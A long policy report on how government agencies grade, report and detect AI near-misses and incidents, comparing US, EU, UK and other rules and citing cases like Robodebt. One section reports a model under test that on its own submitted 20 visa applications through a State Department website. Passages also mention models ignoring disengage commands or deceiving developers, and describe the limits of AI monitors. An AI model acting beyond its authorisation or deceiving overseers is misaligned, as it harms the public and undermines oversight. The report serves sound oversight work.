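| Caseworkers catch fewer errors | 1,000 | 70% | 700 | 300 |
| The tool makes fewer errors | 778 | 90% | 700 | 78 |
| Caseworkers stop recording some catches | 1,000 | 90% | 700 | 100 |

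The manager sees 700 near-misses in each of the last three rows. To tell the rows apart, the agency has to recheck some of the flags that caseworkers upheld. At a 90% catch rate, caseworkers uphold 4,100 of the 5,000 flags, and 100 of those are wrong. At 70%, they uphold 4,300, and 300 are wrong. If the agency rechecked 500 randomly chosen upheld flags, it would find about 12 errors at the 90% rate and about 35 at the 70% rate.

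A rising count of near-misses can mean that more are happening or that more are being reported. Reports of close approaches between aircraft in the UK rose by about 10% in 2024. The UK Airprox Board thinks many events still go unreported and that its own work with pilots may have encouraged more pilots to report. If benefits staff gained a confidential way to report near-misses involving an AI tool, reports would probably show a similar rise even if the tool hadn't changed.

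### Mistaking luck for safety

People can also draw the wrong lesson from a near-miss they know about. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story. Only the outcome changed, with the mission succeeding, failing, or running into a problem that luck kept from ruining it. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated both differently from the one whose mission failed.

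In a second set of experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover when a storm threatened. Those who knew that earlier drives had ended without damage were more likely to drive than those who did not, and they felt the risk was lower.

A safe outcome is some evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Suppose an agency thinks it equally likely that a fault harms someone one time in 100 or one time in 10. After one harmless occurrence, it should raise its confidence in the lower figure from 50% to about 52%. Ten harmless occurrences in a row should raise it to only about 72%. If the agency already knows how often the fault causes harm, another harmless occurrence should not change its estimate.

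A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), found that the effect depends on how people see the event. Participants became less inclined to protect themselves when they saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more inclined when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The study extends earlier work by largely the same researchers, so it is weaker support than an independent replication, and people may choose differently at work than in a written scenario. Still, it suggests a simple precaution for people who write near-miss reports, which is to state the harm that almost happened. "A family was one click from losing its income" is more likely to make somebody act than "Caseworker corrected the flag", which presents the same event as evidence that the system works.

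An organisation can miss many warnings before an accident. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board found 15,214 close-proximity events between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, an average of 390 a month, FlightGlobal reported. According to Gizmodo, the investigators classed 85 of these events as serious and said near-collisions had been reviewed case by case.

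The NTSB's chair said the FAA could have used the data at any time. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* adds that the FAA did not act on concerns from its own local air traffic controllers. The NTSB's finding of probable cause includes the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway approach and the failure to regularly review routes and available data.

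The route was unsafe despite thousands of safe outcomes, but the evidence does not prove that FAA staff took the near-misses as a sign of safety. They may never have looked at them together. AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025) reports that a government audit found a similar habit in the FAA's work on runway incursions, which the agency mostly analysed one airport at a time.

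### A grading scale for agencies

AI has no widely adopted system for tracking near-misses, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, so an agency would have to adapt one. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), guidance from the UN's aviation body, covers a method similar to the European scheme. It cautions that the method was designed only for aviation and needs a list of safeguards suited to the organisation using it, but the method's basic questions also suit AI well.

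The first is how bad the worst credible outcome would have been. "Credible" rules out long chains of unlikely events. For a benefits agency, a minor outcome might be a delay of a few days, and a serious one several weeks without income. A grave outcome would be a death, a lasting injury or serious harm to many people.

The grader then asks what stopped the event and which safeguards remained if that had failed. A safeguard counts only if the agency put it there for this purpose and it works independently of the others. If a supervisor sees the same fraud score as the caseworker and usually approves her decision, they are closer to one safeguard than two. If the error stopped only because someone happened to notice it, the grader records luck. Unlike the European scheme, this one records luck separately from a last safeguard that worked.

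| Worst credible outcome | A safeguard stopped it, with another behind it | The last safeguard stopped it | Only luck stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Low | Low | Medium |
| Serious | Low | Medium | High |
| Grave | Medium | High | High |

Suppose an AI summary of a patient's notes leaves out a severe allergy, and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. If the pharmacy's software blocks the prescription and a nurse would have checked it again at the bedside, the grade is medium. If the patient happens to mention the allergy as the nurse hands over the pill, the grade is high. The error and the result for the patient are the same, but in the second case the hospital had no safeguards left to catch the error.

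A wrong flag that a caseworker clears is usually graded medium, because a family could have gone weeks without money and the caseworker's review is the last check. The agency can grade all 900 as a group every month and look individually at those caught only by luck or with an unusual cause.

Grading by potential harm also catches faults that a scale of actual harm would rank low. In the escalation test by Gomez and colleagues, a platform for AI agents had exposed its database. The harm scored 2 or 3 out of 5 but could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. The case triggered an alert under their near-miss criterion.

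Any such scale depends on probabilities that are poorly known for AI systems. NRC's analysts have a model of each plant and estimates of how often its parts fail, but a benefits agency may not know what share of errors its caseworkers catch to within 20 percentage points, and last year's figure may be useless after a software update. The agency also rarely knows how often its safeguards fail together. If two reviewers each catch 90% of wrong flags independently, 10 of every 1,000 get past both, but 100 do if the second reviewer always follows the first.

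That tenfold uncertainty is larger than the gap between many grades, so an agency should not follow European aviation in turning grades into points and adding them up. The grades are good enough to decide which events to look at first. If the agency assumed a catch rate of 90% but then measures 70%, it should go back to the near-misses it graded low because caseworkers were there to stop them.

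## Which rules require reports, from whom and how fast

Even an agency that grades its near-misses carefully can keep them to itself unless a rule requires it to report them. A workable rule specifies who must report, to whom, how soon, and the consequences of not reporting. Few rules do this for agencies' own use of AI. The law firm Wiley wrote in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (June 2026) that no US federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents. Most of the fixed deadlines apply to companies, whose reports may never reach the agency that uses the product.

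### The proposed Defense Department programme

The House defence bill would change this for one department. It would add a section, 2224b, to Title 10 of the US Code, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces. The House Armed Services Committee reported a version on 15 June 2026 under which the Secretary of Defense would set up a single programme and name an official to run it. It would work like this:

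1. Someone finds an incident or a vulnerability and promptly reports it to the official.
2. The official puts the report into a standard form and decides whether it needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response.
3. At the two higher levels, the official coordinates the response, which could include repairs, new tests or limits on where units may use the system. A department-wide matter also needs a corrective action plan.
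4. The official looks for trends across all the reports and issues alerts and guidance.
5. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Secretary tells the congressional defence committees how many reports came in, how the official sorted them, what patterns emerged and what the department did about them.

The bill doesn't define "prompt" in days, say who must report, or set a penalty for anyone who fails to report. The Secretary would have to decide whether the duty falls on the operator who saw the failure, her commander, the programme manager or the vendor. Wiley's lawyers found that the first draft also didn't say who must report. The department could fill all three gaps in its own regulations, but the section doesn't require it to.

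Another section of the same bill sets a target of making new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Thousands of staff could therefore be using a model within a month, with no fixed deadline for reporting failures.

The House Armed Services Committee strengthened the programme between its May draft and the June version. The programme's purpose now includes finding failures that arise between people and machines, which the May draft did not mention. The June definition of an incident also covers cases where a system ignores an operator's command to disengage or behaves in a way that raises concerns about control and autonomy. The yearly report would now have to describe every AI incident that kills or injures a member of the armed forces, including its cause and any corrective action.

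That last requirement leaves out civilians. If an AI-recommended strike killed a family, Congress might see it only as one more report in the yearly total. Legislators can ask about particular cases, but only those they have already heard of. Elsewhere in the bill, for example, they request a report on the investigation into civilian harm at the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School.

Wiley mainly objects that the definitions are "incredibly broad" and that contractors may hesitate to share unfinished models if every weakness must be reported. The concern has some merit because the programme covers development and testing, where engineers try to make systems fail. Read literally, the bill could require 50 reports from a team that gets a prototype to bypass its guardrails 50 times in a week. The department could avoid this by letting test teams report in batches. Exempting them would be harder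 to justify, since weaknesses found in testing are the cheapest to fix.

As of 8 December 2026 the programme is a proposal, so no one in the department has to follow it. The House passed the wider bill on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers to reconcile the House bill with a Senate bill, S. 4784. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* tracks both bills. Congress passes a defence authorisation act nearly every year, so some version will probably become law, but individual sections often change or disappear before then.

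The June bill's research title contained two AI-related pilot programmes, one on automated data security for AI systems and one on technology for recording which human authorised a consequential action. Only the first is still in the research title of the negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The reporting programme will bind the department only if section 2224b is in the Act that the president signs, and its wording may differ from the June version described here.

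### What civilian agencies must do

The main rule for civilian agencies in the United States is memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for high-impact AI. An agency must test each high-impact system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it, keep suitable human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. After that, an agency must stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet these requirements, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

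An agency that monitors its tool and hears appeals should learn about many of its mistakes. But the memorandum does not require agencies to report each failure to OMB, and an agency can complete the yearly inventory without describing any failures.

Suppose the benefits agency were a US federal body and found that its tool had wrongly stopped payments to 60 people who had moved house. Under M-25-21 it should correct the tool and hear the appeals, but it would not have to report the incident to anyone outside the agency. If an intruder had broken in and altered the tool, causing the same losses to claimants, the agency would generally have to notify CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within an hour of identifying the breach.

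The federal government already runs a fast reporting system for one kind of computer failure and could extend the same practices to AI failures. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical guidance for agencies, is exploring new recommendations on AI incidents under the administration's AI Action Plan. Such recommendations would give agencies a common method, though probably not a duty to use it.

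Australia, Canada and the UK also concentrate on supervising and describing AI systems:

- Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government makes named officials accountable for AI use. Its second version, from December 2025, also expects agencies to have their own process for handling AI incidents.
- Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires departments to assess a system's impact before launch, publish the assessment, monitor outcomes and give people a way to challenge a decision. The assessment form asks whether the department will log each time a person overrides the system.
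- The UK requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public. A record describes how the tool works and what risks the department expects.

The Canadian question about overrides is the most useful of these for incident reporting, because a log of overrides would automatically capture the benefits agency's 900 cleared flags. But the log stays inside the department, so another department with the same tool may never see it.

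Under UK data protection law, a government department must normally report a personal data breach to the Information Commissioner within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. A wrong decision based on correctly handled data does not have to be reported under this rule.

### Public authorities under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is the clearest example of a law that makes public bodies report failures of AI they use. The duty covers high-risk systems, which include many of those that decide who gets public benefits. A public authority that uses one is a deployer. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. ("Provider" is the Act's term for the developer that puts a system on the market or into service.)

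If the authority has reason to think that the system poses a serious risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the regulator, which is the national market surveillance authority. If the authority using the system identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the regulator.

The provider then has to file a formal report. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within these limits after it becomes aware of the incident:

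| Type of serious incident | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

Suppose a public hospital and its supplier both learn on 1 March that an AI triage tool probably contributed to a patient's death. The hospital must contact the supplier and the regulator at once, and the supplier must report by 11 March. If the patient had survived with a serious injury, the supplier would have until 16 March. In either case, the supplier can submit an incomplete first report and finish its investigation later.

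An agency must sometimes file the formal report itself. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duty. An authority that builds a high-risk system and puts it into service under its own name, as Amsterdam set out to do with Smart Check, is both provider and deployer, so it also has that duty. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data when they report.

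A fault in a benefits system may be too small to trigger the deadlines. If it stops payments to 60 families, for example, it may not meet the European Commission's "large scale" test for breaches of rights. A deployer that neglects its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but each member state decides how far fines apply to public authorities.

The start date has also moved. The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An authority should check the amended text before relying on the original date.

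### Reports from defence contractors

An agency that buys its AI can require reports through the contract, without waiting for a general law on AI companies. Gillibrand's June bill in the U.S. Senate, S. 4656, would require a reporting clause in every contract under which a company supplies a frontier model to the Pentagon. New contracts would need the clause from 30 days after the bill became law, and the department would have 90 days to add it to existing ones.

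A contractor would have 72 hours from discovery to report a theft, a foreign approach, a compromised supply chain or tampering, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour by the model. The Secretary of Defense would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees of both chambers. If a contractor discovered a theft on 1 March, it would have to report it to the Pentagon by 4 March, and the Secretary would have to notify the committees by 11 March at the latest.

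The seven-day duty to notify Congress would also apply if the department discovered the incident itself. The House programme sets no such fixed deadline for a US agency. Because the bill focuses on security, the duty would still not cover most mistaken strikes. The bill also calls for procedures that let the people responsible for high-consequence systems refer odd outputs and significant incidents for further review, but it sets no time limit for that.

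The bill has two gaps that would need fixing. Its deadlines for contractors do not cover any kinds of incident that the Secretary adds to the list. It also does not name the units that use the model, which most need a warning, among the recipients of reports, although the Secretary could add them. The department would pass each report to the contracting officer, several technology and acquisition offices, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command. Intelligence analysts who had been getting deceptive answers from a model, for example, would need to know sooner than the committees in Congress.

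In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed a second bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It would require the Secretary to issue regulations within 180 days for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. It uses the same 72-hour and seven-day periods. The companies would also have to describe their security practices and who has access to their model weights, and certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate and complete.

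The two bills start the seven-day reporting period at different points. Under the October bill, as Vincent reports it, the period starts when the company discovers that the problem is material, so a company could spend a month deciding whether a strange pattern of behaviour was material and still report on time. Under S. 4656, the June bill, it starts when the company discovers behaviour that the department's guidance specifies or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The June wording is better for the department because a company cannot postpone the deadline by delaying its own judgement.

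The $100 million threshold would spare small suppliers the paperwork, but it would also exempt a small company whose model did sensitive work. S. 4656 has no minimum contract value and lets the Secretary designate models by their importance to national security.

The reporting section of S. 4656 contains no penalty. Since the duty would be part of the contract, a company that hid an incident would be in breach, and the department could presumably use its ordinary remedies, up to ending the contract. The threat of ending the contract is weaker if the department depends on the model and has no ready replacement. Like the October bill, S. 4656 is a proposal. Gillibrand introduced it on 2 June 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee the same day.

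Civilian agencies could adopt the same approach without a new law by writing a reporting clause into their next contract. A benefits agency might require its vendor to report within 72 hours any fault that another customer finds in the fraud tool. A vendor with many customers will often learn of a fault before any one agency does.

### State laws on AI companies

California's law on frontier AI developers has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

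New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law is due to take effect in January 2027.

Unlike the federal bills, these laws carry penalties, but they give agencies little direct help. Few failures meet their high thresholds for reporting, and the reports go to a state office, not to the developer's customers. California's emergency office may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government, but it does not have to. A county welfare department that runs its eligibility checks on a frontier model could not count on being told that the model had deceived its developer.

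### The visa applications

In October 2026 the White House told AI companies to report incidents after a model under test had used a government website. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays Axios's account. On 8 October Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas, one in May and 19 in August, through a public form on the department's site. A department official said that nobody had processed the applications and that the model had not compromised any of the department's systems.

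The next day Anthropic published a report that confirmed several incidents without naming the systems involved. A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force then told Axios that AI companies had to disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Anthropic told the task force that the activity had stopped.

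The statement specified no penalty or means of enforcement. Unless the administration ties the demand to a statute or regulation, it will probably have to rely on its influence as a customer and on companies' wish to avoid a public fight. That may be enough to persuade a company that wants federal contracts to comply, but a company that sells nothing to the government has less to lose by refusing. Companies that have just discovered something embarrassing also have the strongest reason to keep quiet.

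Still, the demand covers events that the other rules would not. Twenty unprocessed visa applications fall well short of California's threshold. The House programme would not apply because the form belongs to the State Department. S. 4656 lists "unauthorized autonomous action" among the behaviours to report, but that clause binds only Pentagon suppliers. Vincent notes that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of the AI agreements it announced in May 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models.

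The episode also shows how easily another organization's AI incident can affect an agency. The State Department had not deployed the model, and a visa form filled in by software may look much like any other to its staff. A reporting system for agencies therefore needs a way to receive reports from outside companies and match them to the agency's own records.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic told the State Department at least 38 days after the August applications and at least 130 days after the one in May. Deadlines of 72 hours or 15 days generally run from when a company discovers or determines that something has happened, so these delays alone don't show that Anthropic would have missed one. That depends on when its staff noticed what the model had done.

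Starting the deadline at discovery is fair because nobody can report a failure they don't know about, but it also rewards organisations for not looking. An agency that never checks its fraud tool can miss every failure without breaking a deadline, and it avoids the reports that weekly checks would soon produce. The EU Act partly solves this by requiring deployers to monitor their systems as well as report incidents. M-25-21 requires monitoring but not incident reports, and the House programme would require incident reports but doesn't say how thoroughly the department must look for incidents.

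The deadline should be shorter when more agencies are exposed to the same failure. Suppose a faulty update to a benefits tool wrongly cuts off 20 families a week at each agency that installs it. If six other agencies have installed it, they will together cut off 120 families a week until somebody warns them. About 51 families would lose money before a warning sent after three days, compared with about 257 before one sent after 15 days.

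Early reports are often wrong, which is the argument against short deadlines. After three days the first agency may know only that complaints have risen. S. 4656 sensibly calls for an initial report of whatever the contractor knows, followed by updates. An agency could do the same, sending a few lines within 72 hours and a fuller account later. The early report protects families only if the office that receives it warns the other six agencies. Of the rules described here, only the House programme would give one official the job of sending such alerts for an agency's own AI.

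### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Sanction | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House defence bill, section 2224b | Defense Department staff, possibly contractors | One designated official, with a yearly report to Congress | "Prompt", with no number of days | None in the section | Proposal, in the committee's June 2026 version |
| Memorandum M-25-21 | US civilian agencies | No outside report of individual incidents | None | Agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not comply | Issued April 2025 |
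| EU AI Act, deployers | Public authorities and others that use high-risk AI | Provider first, then distributor and regulator | Immediately | Fines, but each country decides how far they apply to public bodies | Adopted 2024; Commission proposed a later start |
| EU AI Act, providers | Companies, and authorities that build their own systems | National regulator | 2, 10 or 15 days | Set by each country | Adopted 2024; Commission proposed a later start |
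| S. 4656, contractors | Suppliers of frontier models to the Pentagon | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | 72 hours or 7 days | None in the section; contract remedies may apply | Introduced June 2026 |
| S. 4656, department | Secretary of Defense | Armed Services Committees | 7 days | None in the section | Introduced June 2026 |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | AI contractors with deals of $100 million or more | Defense Department | 72 hours or 7 days | Not yet clear | Proposed October 2026 |
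| California law | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York law | Large frontier developers | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Due to take effect January 2027 |
| White House demand | All AI companies | White House task force | No fixed period reported | None specified | Announced October 2026 |

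## How agencies detect incidents

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery has no effect until someone discovers the failure. The first sign may come within minutes from monitoring software or years later from a court. It may also come at some point in between from staff, the people affected, auditors, inspectors or journalists.

### Automated monitors and logs

A monitor is a program that checks a running system and raises an alert when a measurement crosses a limit. At the benefits agency, a monitor could track the share of claims that the tool flags, normally 5%. If a broken data feed doubled that share overnight, the monitor would alert staff by morning. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring that AI companies use. Fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they occur, slower classifiers re-examine whatever the filters flag, and periodic log reviews check for patterns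 that the filters and classifiers would miss.

Monitors are much worse at noticing an answer that is wrong but looks normal. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024 to compare hundreds of thousands of resolved incidents involving generative AI services with an equal number from other cloud services. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents and 13.7% of the others, and monitors reported the rest.

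Monitors miss some incidents partly because a model can return a bad answer without any error. In a smaller set of severe incidents that the researchers classified by hand, 14.5% were of this kind, and it was often users who noticed them. The services were also young, with about 46% still in development or preview, so Microsoft's monitors may have improved since. The records contain only incidents that a person or a monitor noticed, so the true share that monitors miss could be higher than 38.3%.

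False alarms also made up a larger share of the monitors' reports for generative AI (11.0%) than for other services (3.8%). One monitor in the study sends an alert when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. Engineers could lower that limit to catch smaller problems, but they would then spend more time investigating harmless ones.

An agency's monitor would have trouble detecting small faults for the same reason. The benefits tool flags about 96 claims a week, and that number typically varies by about 10 by chance, so a software update that added 10 wrong flags a week would be hard to notice.

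### Staff overrides

When caseworkers overturn a flag, they detect an error within days, usually before anyone loses money. At the benefits agency they overturn 75 flags a month, enough for changes in the tool's error rate to show up quickly. If the tool made 50% more errors and caseworkers still caught 90% of them, they would overturn about 113 flags a month, far more than chance would explain.

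Overrides reveal only the errors that staff recognise, and staff who rely too heavily on the tool recognise fewer. Overrides also miss claims that the tool should have flagged but didn't, because no caseworker opens those files.

Agencies can interpret a change in overrides more easily if they also look at appeals. If overrides and successful appeals both rise, the tool is probably making more errors. If overrides fall while successful appeals rise, caseworkers are probably catching fewer of its errors.

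### Complaints and appeals

Appeals catch errors that staff missed. A successful appeal is strong evidence of an error, because someone has reviewed the case and disagreed with the agency. But many people never appeal, because they miss the deadline, assume the agency is right or are too ill to fight. People also have little reason to appeal against errors in their own favour. The evidence arrives late too, typically weeks or months after a payment has stopped.

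An agency can still turn appeals into an alarm. Suppose half of the 100 people who wrongly lose payment each year appeal and win. That makes 50 successful appeals a year, or about four a month. The monthly number varies by chance, and if the cases are independent of one another, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly *k* successful appeals in a month:

P(*k*) = e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

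Here *m* is the average number of successful appeals per month. With *m* at 4.2, ten or more occur in about 1% of months. If the caseworkers' catch rate falls from 90% to 70%, 300 people a year wrongly lose payment. *m* then rises to 12.5, and ten or more successful appeals occur in about 80% of months. An alarm set at ten would rarely go off without cause and would usually detect the fall within a month or two.

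| Alarm level (successful appeals in a month) | False alarms | Chance of detecting the fall each month | Extra people harmed before the alarm, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | One every 8 months | 97% | 17 |
| 10 | One every 8 years | 80% | 21 |
| 13 | One every 200 years | 48% | 35 |

(The last column multiplies the average wait for an alarm by the 17 extra people a month who lose payment at the lower catch rate.)

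Lowering the alarm threshold from ten to seven spares about four people each time the catch rate collapses, but adds about three unnecessary reviews every two years. That is worthwhile for one tool if a review takes a couple of days. An agency with 50 such tools would get about 77 false alarms a year, and staff might start to ignore them.

The table assumes that the agency decides appeals immediately. If each appeal takes four months, another 67 people lose payment before the agency decides the first affected appeals. This delay matters far more than the choice between seven and ten. The agency could get an earlier but less reliable warning by counting appeals when people lodge them.

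Slow declines are harder to detect. If the tool's wrong flags rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year and caseworkers still catch 90%, successful appeals rise only to about six a month. An alarm set at ten a month would take about ten months on average to go off. An alarm on the yearly total, set at 68, would detect the decline about 80% of the time, with a similar 1% risk of a false alarm, but only after a full year. The override count would probably show the decline in the first month.

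### Audits and inspectors general

An auditor can recheck a random sample of decisions to estimate how much all the other sources miss. However, a yearly audit may not find a fault until nearly a year after it began, and a small sample can miss a fault that affects only a few people.

Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside US federal agencies, can also find that an agency has no means of noticing failures. In October 2025 the Department of Veterans Affairs' inspector general began to review how clinicians used the department's two AI chat tools. Three months later, with the work unfinished, the office considered one finding urgent enough to publish in the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, which provides the department's medical care.)

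The Veterans Health Administration was found to have no formal process for tracking the risks of its AI chat tools, although clinicians could copy the tools' output into patients' records. The Department of Veterans Affairs' chief AI officer and the acting head of its three-person National AI Institute were leading the work on AI in health care through an informal collaboration. Neither of their teams had coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety when introducing the tools.

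The full review in June showed how the gap arose. The department classed Ambient AI Scribe, a tool that listens to appointments and drafts notes, as high-impact, so OMB's minimum practices applied to it. It did not class the chat tools that way, although staff used them for similar work. Of 135 prompts staff had shared in an internal app, VA OIG judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes. The department's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. VA OIG rejected the comparison because a chatbot writes new text, whereas a search engine finds existing pages.

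In 2025 the patient safety centre tried to close part of the gap by asking for an AI category in the incident reporting form, which VHA shares with the Defense Department, but nobody made a formal decision. After the January warning, the department gave the centre a seat on the subcommittee that assesses AI.

Clinicians cannot be expected to catch every error in the drafts. The study by Asgari and colleagues that VA OIG cites for fabrications also found that AI-written notes omitted 3.5% of the sentences with relevant clinical information, and 17% of these omissions were major. An omission is probably harder to spot than a fabrication because nothing on the page looks wrong. VA OIG did not identify any patients harmed by the chat tools, but harm could have gone undetected because of the missing records.

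### Press reports

Journalists can uncover failures that an agency has hidden or never looked for, as they did with HMRC's child benefit stops, but they cover only a small and unrepresentative share of them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-driving cars in California, where companies must report every collision within ten days. It compared those reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies largely on the media.

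From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded between 0 and 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the mandatory reports recorded between 0 and 22 collisions. The two monthly counts barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.123, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Some of this gap is expected, because minor collisions aren't newsworthy. Even so, an agency could not have used press coverage to tell which months had more collisions.

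The average delay between a self-driving incident and its report was 170 days. For deepfakes, the median delay since 2021 was one day, perhaps because a fake video is public from the start. Press reports about wrongly stopped benefits probably also arrive late, because these errors happen in private.

### Why spread-out harm escapes notice

All of these sources work poorly when a fault does moderate harm to many people who don't know one another, because each claimant sees only one error and each tribunal hears only one case. Sidhu and colleagues argue that some such harms come to light only if the people affected report them, and often few do. If only 5% of the people who wrongly lose benefits appealed and won, instead of half, the benefits agency would detect the fall in its catch rate in only 13% of months, compared with 80%, with an alarm set to give about the same rate of false alarms.

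Three government schemes harmed tens or hundreds of thousands of people in this way before anyone stopped them. Only one is known to have used AI in the strict sense of a system that learns from data.

| | Robodebt (Australia) | Childcare benefits affair (Netherlands) | MiDAS (Michigan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it ran | 2015 to 2019 | About 2005 to 2019 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Harm | More than A$750 million wrongly taken from 381,000 people | About 26,000 parents by an early estimate; later counts are higher | About 40,000 people falsely accused of fraud |
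| Error rate | No single figure; results "frequently inaccurate" | No single figure | 93% of the first 22,427 automated findings that the state reviewed |
| What exposed it | Tribunal rulings, then a court case | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists and members of parliament | Claimants' lawyers and a federal lawsuit |
| AI in the strict sense | No, simple averaging | Partly, a self-learning model that chose cases for review | None known, fixed rules |

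Robodebt, an automated scheme to recover overpaid benefits, compared the income people reported each fortnight with their yearly income from tax records, divided evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If she claimed benefits in the second half and truthfully reported no income, the system inferred 13 fortnights of undeclared earnings. She then had to prove otherwise or repay the money. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes this method and says a royal commission, a high-level public inquiry, found the results "frequently inaccurate". The New Daily (2023) gives the total of 381,000 people.

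Some of the people harmed by Robodebt appealed and won. Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that set up the royal commission, said it had counted 424 cases in which tribunals found income averaging wrong, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is about one case for every 900 people harmed. Officials kept using averaging but did not appeal against the rulings. The Canberra Times reported that an appeal would have made the cases public. Without one, each ruling stayed private and helped only the person who had brought the case.

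An outside investigation also failed. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. According to the royal commission, the official had not disclosed legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. An outside reviewer who depends on the agency for documents can be deceived. A mistaken finding that a scheme is lawful may be worse than no review, because critics then have to argue against it.

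The royal commission found that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, so detection was no longer the problem. Figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) show that about 929,000 reviews of people's past income, four in five of the total, came after that point, compared with 220,439 before it.

A claimant brought a test case in February 2019, but the government cancelled the debt before the hearing, leaving the court nothing to decide (University of Sydney, 2023). A second case succeeded that November. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The news agency AAP puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

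In the Netherlands, the tax authority treated parents as fraudsters over small errors in their childcare benefit claims, such as a missing signature, and often demanded that they repay a whole year's benefits. From 2013 a self-learning model scored applications for risk, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was Dutch. The model helped decide whom officials investigated, but the harshest consequences came from how officials and courts read the law. Parents who appealed often lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019, so a count of successful appeals would have understated the harm.

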